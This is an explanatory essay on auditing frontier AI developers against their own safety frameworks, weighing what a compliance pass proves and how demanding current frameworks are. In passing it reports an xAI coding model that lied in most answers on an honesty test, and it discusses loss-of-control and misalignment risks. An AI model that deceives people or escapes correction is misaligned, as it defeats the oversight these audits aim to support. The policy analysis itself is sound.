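# Auditing AI developers against their own safety frameworks: what it proves and whether experience can improve the standards

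## Safety frameworks, audits and the standard an audit needs

Frontier AI developers are companies that build some of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its AI systems. Governments, researchers and some of the companies now want outside auditors to check this safety work, often against the developer's framework. In those cases, the developer has written the standard it is judged by. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much such an audit is worth and whether doing many of them would lead to better standards.

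The disagreement now matters in practice. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place, so some auditors may start before those standards exist.

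### What a safety framework contains

Frameworks differ in length and detail but cover similar topics. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), they specify how a developer analyses the ways its systems could lead to catastrophe, how it gathers evidence about what a system can do, what safety measures would be adequate at a given level of capability, and how it intends to follow the framework and keep it effective. These catastrophes are typically attacks with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

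OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is a fairly compact example. It applies to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three risk categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research). Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's short summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical threshold could open unprecedented routes.

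In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It might do so by automating either a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations. One way to count as Critical is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human intervening.

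A model that crosses a threshold requires safeguards. Before releasing a model rated High for cybersecurity to outsiders, OpenAI must have security controls and protections against misuse that meet its own High standard. Before using the model internally on a large scale, it must also have protections against misalignment, in which the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Version 2 had no worked-out safeguards for Critical models, but OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified some.

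The framework also gives three bodies within OpenAI a role in deciding which safeguards a system needs. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Safety frameworks can change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after a model named Astra came close to the Critical cybersecurity threshold. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. An auditor who uses a framework as the standard therefore has to establish which version applied on which date.

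### How frameworks spread

Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation organisation METR. Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues noted in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

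Lawmakers then began to build on companies' safety frameworks. In 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). The frameworks began as companies' promises about their own conduct. Now that they have a place in legislation, it matters more how well companies write them.

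### The parts of an audit

Audits of very different things share the same structure. Each has a subject, such as a set of accounts, a factory or a company's safety practices, and a criterion, which is the standard the auditor uses to judge the subject. The auditor, who should be independent of the company, gathers evidence about the subject, compares it with the criterion and states a conclusion. People who cannot check for themselves rely on that conclusion. They hope it gives them assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim is true or that the company meets a standard.

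An audit of a frontier AI developer can draw on organisation charts, published policies, internal reports, staff interviews, and technical material such as code and monitoring systems. According to Homewood and colleagues, the people who rely on the audit's conclusion include governments, customers, the public, the company's own directors, and employees who cannot see how their colleagues apply the framework. Rival developers also have an interest, because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released.

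Publishing more information would not serve all these people equally well, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues give this as their main reason for letting outside auditors see non-public material in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which they consider technically and organisationally out of reach for now. The levels do not specify what the conclusion should be about, so an auditor also needs a criterion.

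AI auditing is usually compared to financial auditing. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, for instance, likens future AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison fits the auditor's role but not the source of the standard. A listed company hires and pays its auditor, which is a well-known source of trouble, but it does not decide what counts as profit. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body independent of the companies, sets the accounting rules, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

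Frontier AI developers already accept outside criteria on narrower matters. Anthropic, for example, is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. When an auditor checks a developer against its own safety framework, however, the auditor uses criteria that the developer wrote.

### Compliance, adequacy and capability

An outside party can examine whether a developer follows its safety framework (a compliance review) or whether the framework, and the way the developer carries it out, is good enough to keep risk acceptable (an adequacy review). Homewood and colleagues make this distinction and limit their proposals to compliance reviews. They prefer the word "review" to "audit", arguing that a compliance audit usually concerns legal duties and that audits tend to be more formal and to give more assurance. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing"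 more broadly, to mean both verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, including the company's own policies, regulation and industry best practice.

Testing what a model can do is different from auditing whether a developer follows its own safety framework, although people often discuss the two together. OpenAI's cybersecurity category illustrates the difference.

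| Examination | What the outside party asks | Example from the cybersecurity category |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What can this model do? | Can the model carry out a whole cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target? |
| Compliance review | Did the developer follow its framework? | Did OpenAI have its High-standard safeguards in place before it released a High model? |
| Adequacy review | Is the framework, as the developer applies it, good enough? | Is the High threshold low enough to catch dangerous models, and would the safeguards stop a capable attacker? |

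The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, describes how outside parties take part in testing. Some rerun a developer's own tests, particularly when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. Others use their own methods, try to break through a model's safeguards, or contribute expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology. The Forum's report on these assessments expressly excludes broader auditing.

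Test results can serve as evidence in a compliance or adequacy review, but they cannot replace either one. If an outside tester confirms that a model falls just below the High threshold, readers still do not know whether the company's leaders overruled their advisers on another model, or how well the company protects its models from theft. Brundage and colleagues see this as a reason to audit the whole organisation. They argue that risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and company governance, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

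### What good looks like

An adequacy review examines the framework itself, so it needs a criterion from outside the framework. People in the field often describe what is missing as knowing "what good looks like", meaning an agreed description of sufficient practice. That description would have to be specific enough for two competent auditors examining the same company to reach much the same conclusion, and people outside the company would have to accept it.

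OpenAI's framework shows why an audit is difficult without a shared standard. The framework requires safeguards for a model it rates High to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's advisers and leaders judge what is sufficient. They may judge this well, but an outsider who disagrees has no shared standard to cite.

Several organisations with different interests agree that the standards an audit needs are largely missing. The Frontier Model Forum says that its account of outside testing describes emerging practice and that prescribed standards do not yet exist. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with developers on best practice that could "later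 inform formal technical standards", which implies that those standards are some way off.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI companies at METR, argues that the field does not yet have the shared understanding it would need even to discuss standards for loss-of-control risk. That understanding would cover how large the risk currently is, what companies are doing about it and how well their efforts work. In Cotra's view, developers' claims about these things are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra therefore considers talk of auditing premature and thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. The argument concerns loss of control and need not hold to the same degree for every other risk in a framework.

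Standards for the auditors themselves are another gap. In a March 2024 report on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration said that independent evaluations presented as audits will require both audit criteria, which describe what the company must do, and auditor criteria, which describe who may judge it and how (NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*). Much of the recent criticism about missing standards concerns auditor criteria. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit entails. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the White House agreement leaves open who qualifies as an auditor and what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that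 sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the agreement does omit these points. Better rules for auditors would make their conclusions more trustworthy but would not strengthen a weak framework.

Critics of auditing developers against their own frameworks argue that if the criterion is weak, proof that a developer meets it gives little assurance that the risk is acceptable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) makes the related complaint that European regulators must enforce rules on frontier safety while the companies' own criteria still partly define what safety means. Defenders reply that only the leading developers yet know enough to write a framework. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly describe California's law as trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own practices while government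 bodies verify the results. Defenders also argue that experience of real audits will show how to improve the standards, and Brundage and colleagues count learning from real-world outcomes among the benefits they expect from auditing.

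## What passing an audit against one's own framework shows

How much a pass shows depends on how the auditor reached it. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues worked through the choices involved in running a compliance review. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had by then promised to commission such reviews, but there seemed to be no practical guidance on how to run one. Many of the methods Homewood and colleagues propose come from industries such as finance and cybersecurity, where compliance reviews are common.

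### Making a promise checkable

A safety framework is mostly prose, so the auditor has to pick out its commitments and decide what would count as keeping each one. Homewood and colleagues call this operationalisation, or turning a broad commitment into specific points to check.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), shows why this is hard. For its risk reports, Anthropic promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, meaning the reasons to think its models are dangerous. It publishes these reports every three to six months to describe the risks its systems pose and explain why it judges them acceptable. Anthropic mentions capability tests as one form of investigation, but it does not define how much effort is significant.

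The simplest way to assess this promise is to grade it as written. The auditor looks at what Anthropic did and marks the commitment as passed or failed, or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This takes little work, and the results are easy to follow because each grade applies to a specific sentence anyone can look up. But two competent auditors could disagree about the same set of tests. One might compare Anthropic's effort with what other developers do, and the other with the size of the possible harm.

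An auditor can also work from controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that change a risk. The company, or a firm it hires, states the outcome required to keep the commitment, lists the controls that support that outcome, and puts any missing ones in place before the review. The auditor then tests a random selection of the controls. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, a developer wants its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) to stay accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing possible threats every quarter, and the auditor answers yes or no for each.

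The outcome for "significant effort" might be that Anthropic would notice if a model had a dangerous capability. The controls might be that staff test for every category of risk before each report, that they use the standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that someone outside the testing team tries to argue that the risk is higher than the draft suggests.

Finally, an auditor can grade the maturity of the company's processes, usually on five levels. At the lowest level, staff improvise. At the third, which is often the target, they consistently follow a fully defined process. For "significant effort", the lowest level might mean that staff investigate risks when the release schedule leaves time. The third might mean that they apply a written method to every model and report the results to the people who decide on release. Homewood and colleagues think this approach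 probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels of performance, whereas compliance requires only one.

Whichever method the auditor uses, someone has to decide what "significant effort" means, and that decision can determine whether the company passes. In October 2024, Anthropic published a check of its own compliance with an earlier version of its policy, now on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). The company found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low. If the "significant effort" promise had been in force then, an auditor who only counted tests could have passed the company, while one whose controls covered testing techniques would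 have recorded a gap.

An auditor who makes a vague commitment checkable is therefore helping to set the standard. Even if the company writes the controls, the auditor has to accept or dispute them. Disputes are likely, because Anthropic gives its own Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, the job of making judgement calls about how to interpret it. An auditor who grades the commitment as written still has to interpret it, but nobody else can examine that interpretation. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that still need to be made checkable, which would at least show where such decisions are being made.

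### The evidence behind a pass

The auditor also needs evidence that the company did what it promised. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources of this evidence into four tiers. The last column of the table below shows how each tier applies to Anthropic's promise.

| Tier | Typical sources | What an auditor could learn about "significant effort" |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from managers | Whether Anthropic has given anyone the job of investigating risk |
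| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | Whether staff planned the tests and recorded the results |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, watching a task from start to finish | Whether staff had time to test properly |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, the auditor's own tests | Whether harder testing would have found more |

Structural sources are inexpensive to use and reveal few secrets, but on their own they show how the company intends to govern itself and very little about whether it does. Technical sources can give the most confidence, but they expose the company's most sensitive information and can require scarce expertise and a lot of computing power.

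Companies have good reason to worry about that exposure. One study cited by Homewood and colleagues counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security compliance review and later exploited it to access sensitive data belonging to the bank Capital One. Reviewers can reduce the risk by working in secure document rooms and leaving a record of every file they open. Even so, a developer that fears leaks will tend to offer auditors the evidence that gives them the least confidence.

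These choices produce very different audits. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads structural documents and grades the framework as written. The company acknowledges that a review took place, but it doesn't commit to delaying its plans if the result is bad and sets no date for the next review. In the "comprehensive" version, the accounting firm brings in technical experts, uses all four tiers of evidence and tests a detailed set of controls. The company publishes a summary every year, shares fuller results confidentially with customers and government bodies, and holds back certain development or release decisions until it complies in key areas. After either audit, a company could truthfully say that it had passed an outside review of its safety framework.

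### The objection, premise by premise

Even the comprehensive version does not answer the critics' complaint that the criteria are weak. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the example of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published to satisfy California's SB 53 and which is thinner than its voluntary policy. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against this framework because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

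Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. The developer writes the criterion.
2. The developer can make the criterion weak, vague or easy to change.
3. The auditor may judge the developer only against that criterion.
4. So a pass gives outsiders little reason to believe that the risk is acceptable.

Developers write the criteria they are audited against. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Defenders mostly accept this and justify it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait leave society exposed. Trusting companies for now, on condition that they disclose their evidence, is a way to learn enough to write better rules later. That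 may be a good reason to accept self-written criteria for a time, but it does not make passing an audit against them more informative.

A better reply is that the developer writes only part of the criterion. Someone has to specify what "significant effort" means, and an auditor who does so helps write the criterion. But an auditor can only interpret the developer's promises, however strictly, and cannot add new ones. For example, no interpretation of "significant effort" would require Anthropic to stop training a model that turned out to be dangerous.

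Developers are also free to write weak criteria and to change them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Gallagher reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) criticizes OpenAI for asking itself to evaluate certain risks without strictly requiring itself to.

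The best reply is that companies can use the same freedom to repair a bad rule. Anthropic's 2024 self-check is a small example. The company had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It explained that the delay had let its teams test the models better, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. This is a plausible improvement, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous capability. But the company had relaxed a deadline it had just missed, and a later auditor would have to pass it for a gap that the old rule forbade. A compliance review does not address adequacy, so it would not show whether the new rule is better.

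Developers do face public criticism for changing a rule, but an auditor's verdict will not show it. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its framework by the day it takes effect and to recording what has changed, and critics such as Gallagher use those records.

A compliance review, by definition, judges a developer only against its own criteria. Anthropic has promised to commission one roughly once a year and says it will examine "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of this promise 75% for external audit, one of its higher marks, but criticised the restriction to procedure because it leaves the level of risk and the effectiveness of the company's controls unassessed. G42 scored 90% for promising annual compliance audits and outside advice on its assessments. OpenAI scored 50%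 because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but no audit of whether it follows its framework.

Not all audits need to have this restriction. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures and criteria instead of having to accept the company's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving METR what it calls employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. So the objection applies to compliance reviews, not to every outside examination of a developer. It still covers a good deal, because Illinois will also require auditors to check compliance under a law signed in July 2026, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.

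Even if all three premises hold for a given audit, the conclusion does not follow automatically, because outsiders can read the framework for themselves. A biosecurity expert who thinks a developer's published safeguards are good enough needs to know only whether the company really uses them, which an outsider cannot see. A pass provides that missing information. For other readers, the value of a pass depends on what they think of the framework, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

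### What a pass does to a reader's confidence

The figures here are hypothetical. Suppose risk is acceptable only if the developer's framework is adequate and the developer follows it. Before any audit, a reader puts the probability that the framework is adequate at 0.4 and the probability that the developer follows it at 0.7, and treats the two as independent. The reader's confidence that both hold is then 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

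Now suppose that the auditor passes 95% of companies that follow their frameworks and, by mistake, 20% of those that do not. Out of 1,000 companies like this one, 700 follow their frameworks and 665 of them pass. Of the 300 that do not, 60 pass. That makes 725 passes, of which 665 are correct:

P(followed, given a pass) = 665 / 725 ≈ 0.92

The pass does not change the reader's view of the framework, so the reader's confidence that both conditions hold rises to 0.4 × 0.92, or about 0.37. Even an auditor who never made a mistake could raise it only to 0.40, which is the reader's confidence that the framework is adequate.

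| Situation | Framework adequate | Framework followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| After a pass | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| After a pass from a perfect auditor | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| After a fail | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| After a pass, if audits have led companies to write weaker frameworks | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

The last row shows the most serious worry for supporters of these audits, which is that a company expecting an auditor to check every promise has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. If that lowers the chance of an adequate framework even fairly modestly, from 0.4 to 0.3, a pass leaves the reader about as confident as before audits existed.

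Audits could also make companies more likely to keep their promises. If the prospect of an audit raised the probability of compliance from 0.7 to 0.85 and frameworks stayed the same, the reader's confidence would rise to 0.34 before anyone saw the result, and to about 0.39 after a pass. If audits had both effects, confidence after a pass would be about 0.29. So the case for compliance reviews depends partly on whether they improve conduct more than they weaken promises, which is an empirical question.

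A pass is also more informative when the framework is better. A reader who is 90% sure that a framework is adequate would go from 0.63 to about 0.83 after a pass, more than twice the gain in the first case. A compliance review therefore adds the most when someone else has already established that the framework is good.

A fail changes the reader's confidence far more than a pass does, cutting it from 0.28 to about 0.05. This follows from the assumption that most companies comply and most compliant companies pass, so the reader already expects a pass. The public would therefore lose a lot of information if companies could withhold unfavourable results, which some of the disclosure options described by Homewood and colleagues would allow.

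The assumption of independence may not hold. Demanding frameworks are harder to follow, so a pass may partly reflect an easy framework. If companies follow adequate frameworks 60% of the time and inadequate ones about 77% of the time, average compliance is still 0.7, but confidence after a pass reaches only about 0.31. But a company that takes safety seriously may both write a good framework and follow it. If compliance is 85% for adequate frameworks and 60% for inadequate ones, a pass raises confidence to about 0.45, above the ceiling of 0.40 in the simpler calculation. Nobody yet has enough audit results to know which pattern is more common.

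The calculation also leaves out companies that do more than their frameworks require. Anthropic, for instance, clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause development when its policy does not require a pause. A company with a weak framework may be safer in practice than the framework requires, but an auditor who checks only compliance has no reason to check for this.

### Where false passes come from

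The assumed 20% rate of false passes could be too high or too low. If auditors passed half of all noncompliant companies, confidence after a pass would be about 0.33. If they passed every company, a pass would provide no evidence and confidence would stay at 0.28.

One source of false passes is auditors' financial interest in keeping large clients. A small firm may depend on a single AI developer for much of its income. Some auditors also sell consulting or model testing to the same client, which gives them another reason to avoid reporting a bad result. Homewood and colleagues note an opposing incentive, since companies tend to seek out auditors with a good reputation, which a careless auditor could lose.

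Auditors may also lack expertise. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews and of handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. When Homewood and colleagues compared them in 2025 with organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, the testers knew frontier AI well but had less experience of compliance reviews and handling secrets. A joint team could cover both needs, though it would cost more to set up and could leave it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

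A false pass is hard even to define when commitments are vague. NYU Stern gives the example of a developer writing that it "may also solicit external expert input", a statement the company cannot violate. If a framework contains many such sentences, the review becomes box-ticking. An honest auditor can report that there is not enough information to determine compliance.

Precise controls can also lead to box-ticking. In the mock example about keeping a safety case accurate, the developer satisfies one control by naming two people as monitors. The auditor can confirm this without finding out whether either has ever questioned the safety case. Interviews and direct observation would help here, which is one reason the type of evidence matters as much as the list of controls.

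Interviews work only if staff are candid. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up would change anything, or have money at stake. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment with internal auditors in which groups behaved dishonestly when they shared a reward, and point out that a successful model release or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect. Lawyers may also discourage candor, since a record that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help to prove negligence in court. If auditors read internal messages, staff may move sensitive conversations to channels that keep no record.

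Companies can reduce these pressures with anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic already lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously, updates its board on these reports every quarter, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. An auditor could check whether staff know about these channels and trust them.

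Auditors may also become too friendly with the people they examine. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people and that documents alone are useless to them. But he also warned that auditors who work at a desk inside the company and join its Friday drinks will find it difficult to criticise new friends. The access auditors need can therefore make them less independent, and a company cannot solve this by giving them more documents.

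Even a correct pass loses value over time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as AI systems change, and they want conclusions to lapse automatically once the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. With annual reviews, staff may also behave better around the expected date and relax afterwards. If model releases triggered the reviews instead, staff would be most careful when the risk is highest, but companies are likely to resist anything that could delay a release.

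A misleading pass can do more harm than no audit if it makes directors or governments less careful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Auditors can limit this danger by stating which commitments they checked, what evidence they saw, and that they did not judge whether the framework was good enough.

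### What a pass is still worth

Compliance reviews are needed because developers have been accused several times of breaking their own rules. Gallagher describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and which was the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. No independent body existed to settle the matter before release. An auditor with access to internal documents could at least have found out how OpenAI's staff had read the wording before a release depended on it.

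Google's case raised a factual question that an auditor could have answered more easily. In the same month, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. The company first told Gallagher that its evaluations of the earlier model applied, then added that it had done further safety evaluations. An auditor with access to the test records and system logs could check which model was running and what Google had tested.

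In August 2025, the developer xAI committed not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. A compliance review could have exposed this quickly. A later xAI model scored 49%, which met the commitment, so it would have passed such a review. But few people would take that score as proof that a model is honest enough to be safe.

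Reviews can also change behaviour before anyone reads the result. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. They also note that staff sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management. These findings do not come from AI companies, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

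Directors stand to gain a good deal from an audit, because much of what they know about safety comes from the managers they oversee. According to Stan, the six companies that reached an agreement with the White House aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027. An outside review would give such a committee a second account to compare with management's. Staff could read a lightly redacted version of the review under a confidentiality agreement. A pass gives both groups some of the assurance they lack, and they can act on a detailed list of failures.

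The main benefit of an outside audit for the public is that they are more likely to find out when a company breaks a promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined earlier pledges to the US government and found that the public had no way to check what companies had done on any of them except the one on public reporting. A company could simply declare that it had kept its word. An outside audit requires it to persuade a reviewer who has seen the evidence, and if the reviewer publishes the result, customers, journalists and regulators can hold the company to its promises.

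The company can make the consequences of a breach even more serious by deciding in advance how it will respond to a bad result. Homewood and colleagues suggest that it could hold back a release, or stop using a new model internally, until it has fixed failures in areas it named before the review. Managers would then have a commercial reason to keep the framework's promises, and a stronger reason to be careful about which promises they include.

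## How demanding, precise and stable developers' frameworks are

Passing an audit means more when the developer's framework is good. The framework should be demanding enough that following it keeps risk acceptable, precise enough for two auditors to agree on whether the developer followed it, and stable enough that the developer cannot drop a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### Scores against standards from other industries

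The most detailed evidence on how demanding the frameworks are comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 and since revised, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four areas that count equally: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

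SaferAI took the criteria from a proposal by Campos and colleagues, published earlier in 2025, that adapts risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Three of the assessment's six authors had also worked on that proposal, so SaferAI was largely measuring companies against its own view of good practice. The researchers call the benchmark aspirational and chose it because governments, investors and the public may expect AI companies to offer as much assurance as other high-risk industries do.

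Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether a company defines its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for example as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. Scores run from 0%, when the framework does not mention the subject, to 100%. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

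No company came close to the benchmark. The table shows the six companies most relevant here. The last column combines the highest score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI | Median of all twelve | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 16% | 18% | 54% |
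| Identifying | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Governing | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 16% | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where most companies have not borrowed the risk committees, risk officers and internal audits used in banking or aviation. In analysis and evaluation, even the best existing practices would score only 39%, and SaferAI suggests that the necessary methods may not exist yet. So developers could make much better promises about governance today, but may need new research before they can write good risk thresholds.

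Some of the gaps affect what an auditor could check. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely. OpenAI, for example, puts numbers on severe harm but does not say what chance of it would be acceptable. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Measures against loss of control were even weaker, with a median score of 6%. Security was the most concrete part of some frameworks. Amazon scored 74% there, partly because it names the encryption standards it uses, which an auditor can easily check.

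Few companies had planned for anyone to check their work. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for internal audit, a review by staff who are independent of the people managing the risk. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general internal audit procedures, although it is unclear whether these would cover the risks themselves. G42, Anthropic and OpenAI did comparatively well on external audit, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored only 10% each, for saying that they might involve outside experts. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's marks with some caution. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

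These scores measure documents, so a low score does not show that a company's systems are dangerous. A company may do more than it publishes, or less. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without safety documentation, despite a commitment to share its test results. SaferAI also scored whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. Rankings also depend on the method. SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also counts safety research and other practices, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%.

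The scores are more useful for judging whether a framework can support an audit, because a compliance auditor has to work from the document. The auditor will not hold a company to unpublished safeguards, even excellent ones.

Several of the frameworks have changed since SaferAI scored them. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and the policy is now at version 3.4. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026. Google DeepMind and xAI issued new versions during the assessment, and SaferAI took these into account. Meta has since published a more detailed framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. The scores for the leading developers therefore best reflect their frameworks as they stood in 2025.

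### Risks that nobody has listed or measured

In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI, published a harsher critique, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They argue that a developer can guard against every danger it can think of and still miss the one that leads to catastrophe. They want frameworks to require developers to estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has foreseen, and to halt any work whose risk exceeds its expected benefits.

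A review of frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI found that none stated how much risk would be acceptable after all safeguards were in place, or described a process for estimating it. The review contrasts this with NASA, which frequently publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

All five companies have since revised the frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed, but the complaint about numbers still applied to the later versions that SaferAI scored, where every company got less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance. The complaint about unforeseen dangers also still applied, since nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for committing to look for unknown risks and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI's commitment to look for them seems to have weakened. Collman and colleagues thought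 its December 2023 framework was inadequate on this point, but it did set up a workstream to find new categories of risk, and SaferAI found no such commitment in the later frameworks.

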